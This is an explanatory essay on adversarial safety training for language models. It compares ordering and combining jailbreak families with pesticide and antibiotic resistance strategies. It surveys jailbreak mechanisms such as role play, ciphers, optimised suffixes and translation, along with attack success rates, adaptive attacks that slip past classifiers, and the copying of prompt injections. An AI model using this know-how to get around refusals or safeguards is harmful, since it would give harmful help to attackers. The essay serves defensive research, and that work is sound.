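# Ordering and combining jailbreak families in safety training: what resistance management in farming and medicine can and cannot teach

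## Background: training against jailbreaks and managing resistance

Developers train large language models to refuse requests for harmful help. When people find jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around these refusals, developers often train the models again on those inputs. Jailbreaks fall into families, and a developer can train on one family after another, alternate between families, or use several at once. Farmers and doctors face a similar choice with pesticides and drugs, which they try to order or combine so that pests and germs become resistant as slowly as possible. The question is whether developers who want to slow attackers down can learn from their experience.

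### Jailbreaks and the gaps in refusal training

A jailbreak is an input written to get a model to help with something its safety training should make it refuse. It keeps the harmful purpose of a request but changes the wording around it. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) therefore treats jailbreaking as a failure of invariance, meaning that the model should refuse the same harmful intent whatever its form but does not.

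An attack family is a group of jailbreaks that work in the same way. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) sorts jailbreaks by mechanism, drawing on earlier classifications and an exercise in which 48 master's students attacked an Italian-English model. In role play, the attacker asks the model to speak as a character without rules or places the request inside a story. Persuasion uses appeals to authority, flattery, urgency or threats. In privilege escalation, the attacker pretends to be an administrator or pretends that the model has an unrestricted mode. Obfuscation disguises the text with ciphers, odd spellings or split words. Multi-turn attacks spread the request over a conversation of harmless-looking steps. *TERM* (2026), which tests a defence against seven kinds of attack, includes two more that matter here: translation into languages that safety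 training covers unevenly, and optimised suffixes, which are strings of text that a search algorithm with access to the model's weights appends to the request.

These boundaries are not strict. Attackers often combine role play with other techniques, and *TERM* puts prompts that use role play, encoding and claimed privileges in a single family.

Giarrusso and colleagues cite two reasons why a model that refuses a plain request complies when the same request is disguised. Both come from earlier work by Wei and colleagues. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to follow instructions as well as to refuse, and an attacker can write a prompt in which the training to follow instructions outweighs the training to refuse. The second is mismatched generalisation. A model learns ciphers and minor languages from an enormous body of general text, but its safety training covers a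 much narrower range, so it can understand harmful requests in forms that it hasn't learned to refuse.

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) describes the second cause in statistical terms. A developer wants a low risk of harmful answers over everything people might type, but can only lower the risk over a finite set of examples, and the two risks can differ greatly. The paper's examples are putting the request in the past tense and translating it, neither of which requires any optimisation. These are ordinary sentences that happen to lie outside the training data, and a model that resists an elaborate optimised string may still comply with them.

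*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) shows how much jailbreaks can raise the rate of harmful answers in two open models with no added defence. When the researchers put 100 harmful requests plainly and repeatedly to Qwen2.5-14B, it gave harmful answers to 29. It gave harmful answers to 91 when they added optimised suffixes, and to 92 when a second model refined rewordings of the requests by trial and error. For Llama-3-8B, the three figures were 37, 59 and 70. Both models are small and date from 2024, so these numbers are a poor guide to current commercial systems, but jailbreaks usually do raise the rate of harmful answers.

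### Adversarial fine-tuning

Adversarial fine-tuning is further training of a model on attacks paired with the responses it should have given. The idea comes from image classifiers, and its objective has two nested parts:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\hat{x}\in\mathcal{A}(x)} \mathcal{L}(\theta;\hat{x})\Big]$$

θ stands for the model's weights, *x* for a harmful request, 𝒜(*x*) for the set of disguises an attacker may put on it, and ℒ for the loss, a number that is high when the model responds badly. The inner maximization searches, for each request, for the disguise that makes the current model behave worst. The outer minimization changes the weights to lower the loss on those disguises. The search then starts again, because the new weights may have new weak points. Akhondzadeh and colleagues, for example, attacked the current model with several methods, kept only the prompts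 that succeeded, trained on those and repeated the cycle, five times for Qwen and seven for Llama.

The set 𝒜(*x*) determines which attack families are used in training. If it contains only suffixes, the inner search finds only suffixes, and the outer update corrects only for them. Choosing an order or combination of families therefore means choosing what 𝒜(*x*) contains in each round. Developers have to choose because the search can take a lot of computing time. According to *MIXAT* (2025), one early method that trained on optimised suffixes needed more than 100 hours of GPU time for a model with seven billion parameters. Many developers therefore use continuous attacks, which need less computation because they slightly change the numerical representation of the words instead of searching for real text. The changed input generally doesn't correspond to any sentence someone could type.

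Language models also need a more elaborate loss than classifiers. A classifier has one right label to defend, whereas a model can put a harmful answer in countless ways, and making one of them less likely leaves the others. *MIXAT* sets out a loss with three terms, each averaged over its training examples:

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\log P_\theta(\hat{y}\mid\hat{x})}_{\text{away}} \;-\; \underbrace{\log P_\theta(y_s\mid\hat{x})}_{\text{toward}} \;-\; \underbrace{\log P_\theta(y\mid x_u)}_{\text{usefulness}}$$

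Training lowers the first term by making a known harmful answer *ŷ* to the attack less probable, and the second by making a safe answer *yₛ* more probable. The third term uses ordinary requests *xᵤ* with good answers *y* to keep safety training from making the model less useful. For the same purpose, Hu and colleagues instead penalise the retrained model when its word probabilities on ordinary prompts drift from the original model's.

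### Attack success and over-refusal

The standard measure of an attack is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which it obtains a harmful answer:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{requests that obtained a harmful answer}}{\text{all harmful requests tried}}$$

An attack success rate (ASR) is easy to calculate, but it depends on what counts as "harmful". Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses Across Seven Large Language Models*, ran five attack families against seven small open models and had another model judge the answers. Plain requests succeeded 7.7% of the time and obfuscated ones 62.3%, counting partial answers with heavy caveats or missing detail. Only 7.1% of the replies to obfuscated requests contained usable harmful content, according to the judge, which the researchers had not yet checked against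 human labels. A cruder judge, which looked for stock refusal phrases, showed a wide gap between two generations of Llama (16.8% against 40.8%), but the gap almost disappeared with the model judge. ASRs from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the papers use the same judge.

An attacker needs only one method to work, so *MIXAT* also reports an at-least-one ASR, the share of requests for which at least one of several attacks succeeds. For Llama-3-8B without added defences, plain requests succeeded in 25% of cases, the strongest single attack in 82.5%, and at least one attack in 90%.

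A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero but is useless. Researchers often measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, with XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts, many of which look dangerous because of words such as "kill". The undefended Qwen model of Akhondzadeh and colleagues complied with 84% of them. After five rounds of their training it complied with 31%, while its score on a broad multiple-choice exam hardly changed, so the exam alone would not have revealed the damage. Including the usefulness term in training greatly reduces over-refusal. After a single round, Llama complied with about 76% of the safe prompts with such a term and none without it. Any plan for ordering or combining attacks also adds over-refusal, which has to stay within an acceptable limit.

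### How a treatment selects for resistance

In biology, resistance is a heritable trait that reduces the harm a treatment does to an organism. Blumstein, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *Biological lessons for strategic resistance management*, give the example of a bacterium whose altered molecular pump makes it less susceptible to antibiotics. Resistance spreads by selection, so the individual insect or bacterium need not learn anything. A treatment kills susceptible individuals, resistant ones survive and reproduce, and the next generation contains more of them. Dusfour, Vontas and colleagues (2019), in *Management of insecticide resistance in the major Aedes vectors of arboviruses*, explain that selection in insects usually acts on rare resistant variants that were already present or that migrants brought in, since useful new mutations seldom arise.

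The process is easy to put in numbers. Madgwick and Kanitz (2022), in *Beyond redundant kill*, both of them employees of the pesticide maker Syngenta, use the textbook equation. If *f* is the share of resistant individuals, and *w*ᵣ and *w*ₛ are the shares of resistant and susceptible individuals that survive, the resistant share in the next generation is

$$f' = \frac{f\,w_r}{f\,w_r + (1-f)\,w_s}$$

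Suppose half of the insects touch an insecticide that kills 90% of the susceptible ones it reaches and none of the resistant ones. Each generation, 55% of susceptible insects and all resistant insects survive, so the ratio of resistant to susceptible insects grows by a factor of about 1.8. Resistant insects become half the population in about 35 generations if they start at one in a billion, and in about 12 if they start at one in a thousand.

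The initial frequency is the starting share of organisms that are resistant. Most strategies for delaying resistance depend on its being low, but it often isn't. Raymond (2019), in *Five rules for resistance management in the antibiotic apocalypse*, cites a hospital trial of two such strategies in which 28% of patients carried resistant bacteria at the start.

Dominance describes how well a single copy of a resistance gene protects its carrier. It applies to organisms that carry two copies of each gene, such as insects and parasitic worms. Bacteria generally carry one, so the concept has little use in hospitals. Hobbs, Graham-Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary and epidemiological considerations for anthelmintic treatments in ruminant livestock*, put dominance on a scale from 0, where an individual with one copy is as vulnerable as one with none, to 1, where one copy protects as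 well as two. Dominance matters because a rare gene is found almost entirely in single-copy carriers. If 1% of the gene copies in a randomly mating population confer resistance, about one individual in 50 has one such copy and only one in 10,000 has two. A treatment that kills the single-copy carriers therefore removes nearly all of the resistance genes. Farmers can partly control dominance, since a high dose may kill carriers that a low dose would spare, as Blumstein and colleagues point out.

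### Five ways to deploy treatments

A sequence uses one treatment until it fails, then switches to the next. Doctors have treated gonorrhoea this way, introducing a new drug as resistance made the old one ineffective. This approach assumes that another effective treatment will be ready each time. Dusfour and colleagues call it "reactive alternation" and do not count it as resistance management. Modellers often use it as the baseline.

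Rotation means alternating treatments on a schedule, before any of them fails. *Mechanisms and Genetic Drivers of Resistance of Insect Pests to Insecticides* gives the example of Australia's cotton industry, which limits consecutive sprays of any one class of insecticide to a single generation of the pest moth *Helicoverpa*. Rotation relies on resistance having a fitness cost, a disadvantage where the treatment is absent, so that resistance to each product declines while that product is out of use. Growers can tell which products to alternate because an industry classification groups insecticides by biochemical target. Jailbreaks have several taxonomies that only partly overlap, so a developer who wanted to rotate attack families would first have to decide what counts as a different family.

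A mosaic uses different treatments at the same time in different individuals or places. In a hospital, one patient receives antibiotic A while the next receives antibiotic B. The assumption is that bacteria move between patients, so a strain resistant to A will often reach someone taking B.

A mixture gives two or more treatments to the same individual at once, as in the standard treatment of tuberculosis. It rests on the assumption that individuals resistant to every component are extremely rare. In Raymond's example, one bacterial cell in a million can resist the first drug and one in a hundred million can resist the second, so only one in 10¹⁴ should resist both. Multiplying the two frequencies is valid only if the resistances are independent, which they are not when there is cross-resistance, where resistance to one treatment also protects against another.

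Madgwick and Kanitz distinguish mosaics from mixtures by whether the same individuals meet both treatments. If two insecticides each reach half of the insects, every insect meets exactly one of them in a mosaic, while in a mixture half meet both and the other half meet neither.

A refuge is a part of the population that the farmer leaves untreated so that susceptible individuals survive. A sheep farmer, for example, can withhold worming drugs from some of the flock, and Hobbs and colleagues simulate withholding them from 10% and 20%. The assumption is that susceptible worms from the untreated sheep will mate with resistant survivors and dilute their genes. This works best when resistance has low dominance, because the next treatment then kills most of the offspring that carry only one copy of the resistance gene. Hobbs and colleagues regard a refuge mainly as an addition to the other strategies,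 since a farmer can combine it with any of the four.

### Hospital "mixing" is a mosaic

Different professions developed and named these strategies separately. The most misleading term is the hospital term "mixing", which means giving different drugs to different patients. This is a mosaic, and Raymond explicitly equates the two. The hospital counterpart of a mixture is combination therapy, in which every patient receives both drugs.

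| Strategy | Other names in use |
|---|---|
| Sequence | responsive alternation, reactive alternation |
| Rotation | cycling (hospitals), alternation, periodic application |
| Mosaic | mixing (hospitals) |
| Mixture | combination therapy (medicine), combination (livestock), pyramiding (genetically modified crops) |
| Refuge | *refugia* |

Specialists also confuse these terms. Blumstein and colleagues write that a mosaic is "also known as mixture" and cite Raymond, who used the word "mixing". In the same box they also use "mixture" for the combination approach, so one word covers two strategies that differ in their defining feature. "Combination" is also ambiguous. In mosquito control it can mean treated bed nets plus sprayed walls in one house, where a mosquito may touch only one of the two. Hobbs, Weetman and Hastings (2023), in *Insecticide resistance management strategies for public health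 control of mosquitoes*, reserve "mixture" for two insecticides in a single product, which the insect cannot encounter separately.

The same mistake is easy to make with training data. A developer who shuffles role-play attacks and suffix attacks into one training set has mixed them in the everyday sense, but each example still contains only one kind of attack. To combine both in one example, someone has to append a suffix to a role-play prompt.

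## Who adapts to whom: three ways to draw the comparison

It is less clear which party corresponds to the pest in adversarial fine-tuning than in farming, because both sides change as developers retrain the model and attackers look for new ways past it. There are three plausible ways to assign the roles, and the choice matters because a finding that is good news under one can be bad news under another.

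| Assignment | Who adapts, and to what | What a manager would order or combine | What the biological strategies delay | Does the developer want that delay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers as pests | Jailbreaks in circulation, to the model's refusals | Defences | The spread of jailbreaks that work | Yes |
| The model as the pest | The model, to attack families | Attack families in training | The model's gain in robustness | No |
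| The model as a crop | Attackers, to the model's robustness | Kinds of robustness within a model | The breakdown of that robustness | Yes |

### Attackers as pests, refusals as the pesticide

In the most obvious version, the jailbreaks in circulation are the pest population, attack families are its strains, and the model's learned refusals are the pesticide. Jailbreaks that get past the refusals spread, while the rest fall out of use. Much of the vocabulary carries over, with the *f* in the selection equation becoming the share of circulating jailbreaks that still work.

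Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured something like a pesticide losing its effect in *JailbreaksOverTime*. They trained a detector, a separate classifier that flags jailbreaks before they reach the model, on the first month of a dataset that runs from February to December 2023. Over the next nine months of data, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. The rise shows that jailbreaks change, but not that attackers were adapting to this detector, because it didn't exist in 2023.

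This version has no place for the order of attacks in training. A farmer rotates pesticides, so a developer would rotate defences. Training on attack families corresponds to manufacturing the pesticide, and attackers, like insects, encounter only the finished product. The order could affect them only if it left particular weaknesses in the finished model, or if the developer released a new version after every round of training. Rotating whole models would also be slow. Piet and colleagues point out that retraining a large model is so expensive that its safety training often lags months behind the latest jailbreaks, whereas they could retrain their detector every week.

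Developers do already combine defences, and there the biologists' question about independence has an exact counterpart. If two safeguards let through shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the same set of attacks, the share that gets past both is

$$\text{ASR}_{12} = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. When the failures are independent, ρ is zero and the shares multiply, as in Raymond's calculation for two drugs. Two safeguards that each let through 10% of attacks would then let through 1% together. If ρ were 0.5, they would let through 5.5%.

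Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use this formula to ask whether real safeguards complement each other. They tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, an old and weakly protected model, because they could only compare failures if the defences sometimes failed. They adapted an attack to each safeguard and recorded which of 100 harmful requests got through. For comparison, they ran the same attack twice against the model with no safeguard, and the two lists of successes had a correlation of 0.62. They couldn't distinguish the correlation for any of the 21 pairs of safeguards from that level. Much of the overlap arises because some requests are easier than others, whatever the defence. Each safeguard was also tested with its own prompts, so 0.62 can't be used directly in the formula. But the experiment doesn't support the assumption of independence. The full stack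 also refused 83% of harmless test prompts, more than the 60% predicted from measurements of the separate parts.

### The model as the pest

Swapping the roles makes the model the population that adapts, attack families the treatments, and the training plan the spraying schedule. This version fits the question of training order well, but it reverses the aim. A farmer wants resistance to evolve slowly and cover as few products as possible, whereas a developer wants the model to become robust quickly and against as many attacks as possible. If a strategy delays resistance in insects, that is a reason not to use it to train a model. The developer also hopes for cross-resistance, which farmers fear, and wants to avoid collateral sensitivity, which doctors can exploit.

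A ranking from pesticide research shows how much the choice of comparison matters. *Combining Selective Pressures to Enhance the Durability of Disease Resistance Genes* (Bourguet, 2016) reports that mixtures keep pesticides useful for longest, followed by mosaics and rotations in a tie, with sequences last. The ranking assumes that the products work in different ways, that farmers use full doses and that resistance hasn't yet evolved. Reversing it would imply that a developer should train on one attack family until the model withstands it and then move on to the next.

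That advice doesn't follow, because the ranking depends on treatments killing their targets. A mixture delays resistance because hardly any insects survive both poisons and pass on genes for resisting either one. A model doesn't die when an attack succeeds during training. The developer calculates how to change its weights to make the harmful answer less likely, and can do this even if the model fails every time. Akhondzadeh and colleagues trained only on attacks that succeeded against the model, which is close to the opposite of natural selection. There is also only one model, so there is no population in which to measure the share of resistant individuals, and no mating to dilute their genes.

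Developers might still get ideas for experiments from warnings to farmers. Blumstein and colleagues mention that raising a dose slowly sometimes produces strong resistance. A developer could test whether a model becomes more robust when training starts with weak attacks and works up to strong ones. But the evidence would have to come from tests on models, because the biological result depends on a process that doesn't occur in training.

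### The model as a crop variety

Plant breeding is a better match. Breeders give crops genes that protect them against disease, and pathogens evolve to overcome those genes. In this comparison, the model is a crop variety, its learned robustness is the variety's set of resistance genes, and attackers are the pathogens. "Resistance" is now a property of the crop, or the model, under attack. Plant scientists call a pathogen that can overcome a crop's resistance *virulent*.

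In the simplest case that Bourguet describes, a resistance gene lets the plant recognise one product of the pathogen and confine the infection to where it began. A strain that no longer makes a recognisable product can still infect the plant. Such genes tend to go through cycles of boom and bust, because farmers plant a protected variety widely, which favours the strains that can infect it. Blackleg, a disease of rapeseed, can overcome a new gene within a few years, according to *Breeding and management of major resistance genes to stem canker/blackleg*. The fungus has enormous local populations, reproduces sexually every year and carries the relevant genes in parts of its genome that mutate quickly.

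Refusal training can be narrow in a similar way, as Hu and colleagues' translated and past-tense requests show. Plants also have broader protection, which comes from many genes with small effects. This protection only reduces disease, but it lasts longer on average. Bourguet suggests it may last longer because a pathogen has to overcome many genes instead of one, and because partial protection puts less pressure on the pathogen to change.

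This assignment of roles fits best because the aims match and training has a counterpart. The breeder and the developer both want protection to last, and both do their work before release, after which the opponent adapts. A developer trains on attack families to build protection into a model, much as a breeder crosses genes into a variety, so the choice of families corresponds to the choice of genes.

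The five strategies carry over with little change. Breeders who put several resistance genes into one plant call this pyramiding, and Bourguet equates it with a mixture. The counterpart for a developer is one model robust to several attack families at once. Growing different varieties side by side is a mosaic, like serving different models to different users. Releasing one gene after another is a sequence, and so is patching a model against each new jailbreak as it becomes a problem. Bourguet argues that, for the pathogen, resistance genes are "not conceptually different from pesticides", so the same ranking should hold, with pyramids at the top. *Mosaics, mixtures, rotations or pyramiding* (Rimbaud, Papaïx and colleagues, 2018) compares the strategies in simulations.

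The match is still imperfect in several ways. Breeders can identify a gene and check whether a plant carries it, but nobody can point to the weights that make a model robust to role play, or count how many separate protections it has. A new gene may mask the effect of an old one but doesn't normally delete it, whereas later training can erase robustness that a model gained earlier, which is called forgetting. A fungal spore that lands on a protected plant dies, but a person whose jailbreak fails can edit it and try again a minute later.

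### Where attackers differ from pathogens

That last difference is part of a larger one. Pathogens vary at random, and the variants that do well leave more offspring. Attackers are people, or programs that people have written, and they behave differently in at least five ways, each of which makes a particular biological result apply less well to them.

Attackers search deliberately for prompts that defeat a defence, so they don't have to wait for one to arise by chance. Most estimates of how long a treatment will last, by contrast, depend on the rarity of whatever defeats it, as in the example from Madgwick and Kanitz. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity and normally separates harmful prompts from harmless ones very well. It blocked none of the prompts from an attack that took it into account, because the search had steered them into the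 range it classifies as harmless. How rare such prompts are in ordinary use is therefore a poor guide to how long a defence will hold.

Attackers also copy jailbreaks that work, from anyone and over any distance. Refuges depend on dilution, in which susceptible insects breed and spread their genes. Selective copying undermines dilution, because people have little reason to copy a jailbreak that fails. Piet and colleagues describe a public website where users uploaded jailbreaks and voted on them, and the most popular appeared near the top of the page.

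*What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) measured copying directly in an online game from 2023 and 2024, in which players used language models to guard their accounts and tried to break into one another's. They attacked with prompt injection, which is text that makes a model set aside its instructions, and could read every attack made on them. Within a week, they had used 10.0% of the successful attacks on them against other players, compared with 0.7% of the failed ones and 0.03% of similar attacks that were circulating at the time but never reached them. Copied texts made up 8.9% of the attacks in the analysis and 23.2% of the successful break-ins. Prompt injection isn't quite jailbreaking, the game rewarded theft, and the models are now old, so the exact rates won't carry over. The preference for copying successful attacks probably will, because it requires only a visible result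 and a text to paste.

Old methods survive in archives, which is a problem for rotation. Rotation relies on resistance being a disadvantage to whatever carries it, but a saved jailbreak takes no effort to keep and doesn't get weaker. The voting website has closed, but Piet and colleagues recovered its contents from the Internet Archive. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which ranks models by how well they withstand attack, likewise took most of its techniques from public sources. If a model loses its robustness to an old family, attackers can return to that family immediately.

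Natural populations also preserve old adaptations, though less completely than written archives do. Wild Australian blowflies still often carry resistance to malathion, an insecticide that farmers used briefly in the 1950s, and the trait existed before the insecticide did. *Resolving resistance adaptations* (Nogueira Alves, Elgar and Wedell, 2026) uses the case to argue that resistance often comes from existing genes and need not reduce fitness. Existing adaptations can also undermine pyramids of resistance genes. Bourguet's conditions for pyramids include that no virulent strain exists beforehand and that pathogens haven't already overcome any of the genes. A developer who trains on published jailbreaks can't assume that either condition holds for the people who wrote them.

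Attackers can combine techniques deliberately, which further weakens the case for mixtures and pyramids. That case depends on multiplying small probabilities, which assumes that a pathogen must acquire each ability independently. Sexual reproduction already weakens this assumption a little by bringing two abilities together in one strain, but it does so at random and can separate them again. An attacker picks two techniques known to work, puts them in one prompt and keeps the result. *AI Security Leaderboard* does this systematically, building what it calls composite attacks from simpler parts.

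Recombination may still matter less than search and copying. *Effects of pathogen reproduction system on the evolutionary and epidemiological control* cites McDonald and Linde's study of 34 plant-pathogen pairs. The way a pathogen reproduced had no significant effect on the risk that it would overcome a resistance gene, but mutation and the movement of genes between populations did. Mutation is the nearest natural equivalent of discovering an attack, and gene movement is the nearest equivalent of copying one. Techniques can also interfere with each other. As Alotaibi and Ahmed note, fluent wording that gets past a filter for odd text does not fool a classifier that checks meaning. A prompt that has to get past several defences at once may be much harder to find, so a pyramid could keep some of its value even against people who combine methods freely.

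Finally, the attackers who matter may be few. *Learning from fungicide resistance* explains that small populations of organisms usually contain less variation and adapt more slowly. This would help the defender if attackers, like those organisms, depended on chance variation. AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* reports that attacks on models behind a company's interface now rarely work for everyday users, while determined experts still succeed. In the game that Chen and colleagues studied, players who had made at least 50 attacks in the previous week did most of the copying, and those who had made none hardly copied.

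How long a defence lasts also has to be measured differently when even a few successful attacks matter. *Assessing the durability and efficiency of landscape-based strategies to deploy plant resistance* separates three moments: when a mutant pathogen first appears, when it first infects a protected plant, and when it has infected so many that it is unlikely to die out. Farmers can tolerate a few infected plants, so much of resistance management aims to delay the third moment. A developer worried that a model will give instructions for a weapon cares about the first successful request. Strategies that keep successful attacks uncommon may do little to delay the first one.

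### Earlier attempts to carry the ideas over

Blumstein and colleagues asked how lessons from managing resistance in pests and germs might apply to people who resist social changes, such as vaccination or giving up their cars. That is a bigger leap than comparing models with crops. They begin by warning about the "jingle fallacy", in which one word hides several meanings. Geneticists use "resistance" to mean a heritable trait, landscape ecologists use it to mean an obstacle to animals' movement, and psychologists use it to mean a reluctance to change. The same confusion can arise with jailbreaks, where "resistance" can refer to an attack that gets past refusals or to a model that withstands attacks.

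They draw seven strategies from biology, including higher doses, several treatments at once and treatments that make resistance as great a disadvantage as possible. They then look for social equivalents. They count information, payments and mandates used together as a combination treatment for vaccine hesitancy, and free buses in one area with rebates for electric cars in another as a mosaic. They found no good social example of making resistance a disadvantage, which matters because rotation depends on that disadvantage. Their closest parallels to jailbreaking are animals that learn, such as the raccoons in Toronto and the cockatoos in Sydney that worked out how to open animal-proof bins without any genetic change.

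Blumstein and colleagues offer all this as hypotheses and don't test them. They stress that biological resistance involves no reasoning and that researchers haven't yet studied the spread of social resistance the way they study the spread of genes. *Alexander Fleming, Antibiotic Resistance, and Relevant Lessons for the Mitigation of Risk* (Stewart, 2023) had already applied lessons from antibiotic resistance to AI, but it compared early efforts to prevent the two dangers and didn't discuss how to schedule treatments.

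*R2AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses immunity as its model and proposes "safe-by-coevolution". As in the comparison with a pest, the AI system is the party that adapts, but here the aims match, because people want an immune system to learn too. A fast filter would handle familiar threats, and a slower model would reason about unfamiliar ones. Both would train continually against a simulated attacker, using new attacks from the outside world. The paper distinguishes this from evolution in a population, because the goal is to improve one lasting system instead of discarding the versions that fail. It also acknowledges that the comparison is limited, since a species can survive the loss of individuals, but an advanced AI system may not be able to recover from a single catastrophic error.

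Their formal argument is short. Let *A*ₜ be the system at step *t*, 𝕄 the set of systems that count as safe, and 𝒞 the training that turns one version into the next. They assume that

$$A_{t_0}\in\mathbb{M} \qquad\text{and}\qquad A_t\in\mathbb{M}\;\Rightarrow\; A_{t+1}=\mathcal{C}(A_t)\in\mathbb{M}$$

so the system starts out safe and every update keeps it safe. It follows by induction that the system is safe at every later step. The logic is sound, but nearly all the difficulty lies in the second assumption. For jailbreaks it means that training against new attacks never reopens an old weakness, and forgetting would violate it. The proposal does include a fallback, in which developers stop, return to trusted earlier versions and rebuild from there. But a version that was safe last year was safe against the attacks known last year.

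Immunity also works partly because of conditions that don't hold for jailbreaks. Nogueira Alves and colleagues explain why pathogens often evolve resistance to antibiotics but rarely to vaccines. A vaccine prepares the body before infection, when the pathogen has had little chance to multiply and diversify, and it usually provokes responses to several targets at once. A developer can try to imitate this broad response by training on many attack families. Acting early is harder, because attackers can practise on a model for as long as they like before they ask for anything harmful.

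Sun and colleagues report no experiments, but other researchers have built systems that train an attacker and a defender against each other. *DARWIN* (2026) tested the released defenders from two of these systems, LSA and MAGIC, against a new attacking program that keeps adapting. The program succeeded more than 92% of the time against each defender. The test came from developers of a rival defence, but it shows that a model can co-evolve with one attacker and remain highly vulnerable to another.

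## Fitness costs: does holding a jailbreak, or blocking one, carry a price?

Rotation relies on resistance having a fitness cost. If models are like protected crops and attackers are like pathogens, either side could have such a cost. A jailbreak might get worse answers than a plain request would get from an undefended model, and a model might become less useful as it learns to block jailbreaks. Researchers have measured both effects.

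### When resistance recedes

Let *e* be the share of susceptible individuals that a treatment kills, and *c* the fitness cost, meaning the share of its offspring that an individual loses by being resistant. The easiest quantity to follow is the odds of resistance, *O*, which is the number of resistant individuals divided by the number of susceptible ones. Without treatment, a resistant individual leaves 1 − *c* offspring for every one that a susceptible individual leaves. With treatment, only a share 1 − *e* of the susceptible individuals survive to reproduce. The odds in the next generation are therefore

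$$O' = \begin{cases} O\cdot\dfrac{1-c}{1-e} & \text{in a treated generation}\\[2ex] O\cdot(1-c) & \text{in an untreated one}\end{cases}$$

If a farmer treats a share *t* of all generations, resistance recedes in the long run when

$$t < \frac{\ln(1-c)}{\ln(1-e)}$$

Suppose a treatment kills 90% of susceptible insects and no resistant ones, and resistant insects leave 10% fewer offspring. Each treated generation multiplies the ratio of resistant to susceptible insects by 9, and each untreated one multiplies it by 0.9. It takes about 21 untreated generations to undo one treated generation, so resistance recedes only if the farmer treats fewer than about one generation in 22. Two treated generations raise the resistant share from 1% to 45%, and it takes 42 generations without treatment to bring it back to 1%.

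The table shows the largest share of generations that a farmer can treat while resistance still declines. The last column is for the earlier example of an insecticide that reaches only half of the susceptible insects and kills 90% of those it reaches.

| Fitness cost | Treatment kills 90% of susceptibles | Treatment kills 45% of susceptibles |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 4.6% | 18% |
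| 30% | 15% | 60% |
| 50% | 30% | 100% |

These figures are discouraging for rotation. A farmer who alternates two products uses each in half of all insect generations. If each product kills 90% of susceptible insects, resistance declines only if it reduces an insect's fitness by more than 68%. With four products in rotation, the reduction still has to exceed 44%.

The order of treatments also makes no difference in this model, because multiplication gives the same result in any order. Ten treated generations in a row lead to the same odds as ten spread over a longer period, if the total number of generations is the same. Rotation can do better than a sequence only through something the model leaves out, such as migration, dominance or a fitness cost that changes over time.

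### Biological costs are uncertain and can shrink

Fitness costs are hard to measure. Researchers can follow resistance genes in wild populations with and without treatment, but other differences between the populations may explain what they see. They can also raise resistant and susceptible insects in a laboratory without insecticide and compare how well each group survives and breeds. This is easier to interpret but less realistic, and laboratory colonies may have a simpler set of resistance mechanisms than wild insects. Dusfour and colleagues warn in a 2019 review that such experiments can make people too optimistic about how readily resistance will disappear. In *Aedes aegypti*, the mosquito that spreads yellow fever, researchers have found fitness costs for mutations that protect against pyrethroids and for enzymes that protect against organophosphates, two major classes of insecticide.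 But at the time of the review, there were very few studies of this mosquito, all from laboratories, and none of its relative the tiger mosquito.

The fitness cost can also shrink through compensatory evolution, in which changes in other genes offset the harm that a resistance gene does. According to Blumstein and colleagues, persistent treatment gives these changes time to spread, which makes resistance more stable. In the recurrence, when the fitness cost falls from 10% to 1%, the break-even point moves from one treated generation in 22 to one in about 230. Pausing treatment therefore works best early, before these changes have removed the fitness cost. Some resistance, like that of the Australian blowflies, may have little fitness cost from the start.

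Even a large fitness cost may not make resistance rare after a switch to another product. Dusfour and colleagues point out that cross-resistance, for example from an enzyme that breaks down both products, can keep resistance common.

### Worse answers from jailbroken models

An attacker who disguises a request may get a worse answer than the model could have given to a plain one. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, define this loss as

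$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{\text{accuracy before refusal training} - \text{accuracy when jailbroken}}{\text{accuracy before refusal training}}$$

The jailbroken accuracy includes only the questions that the model answered, so an attack doesn't look costly just because it often fails.

Instructions for a weapon are hard to grade, so the researchers used questions with known answers. They made Llama 3.1 models refuse school maths problems and multiple-choice biology questions, through instructions or further training, and then jailbroke them. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded maths problems to mention things like bombs, which triggered the model's existing refusals. They also wrote a version about unicorns and other odd but harmless things, to check whether the strange wording alone was causing the errors.

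The loss of accuracy ranged from almost nothing to 92%. Llama 3.1 70B kept nearly all of its accuracy on school maths when the attacker filled the prompt with examples of compliance, but lost about 91% of it when a second model rewrote the context of the question by trial and error. An instruction that simply cancelled the order to refuse did not reduce accuracy, so the loss came from disguising the question. Attacks with similar success rates could reduce accuracy by very different amounts. On Claude, two attacks got answers more than 99% of the time, while accuracy fell by as much as 26%.

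Nikolić and colleagues found no sign that larger Llama models lost less accuracy, but newer evidence suggests that more capable models do. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models made by their employer, Anthropic. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might. Across five sets of science questions, mostly in biology, the weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while the strongest, Opus 4.6 with its longest reasoning, lost 7.7%.

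Much of the difference comes from codes and ciphers, which 19 of the 28 jailbreaks used. Weaker models often failed to decode the question, while stronger ones could decode and answer it. Jailbreaks in ordinary language reduced performance only slightly on every model above Haiku. If this trend continues, the tax will be even smaller for more capable models.

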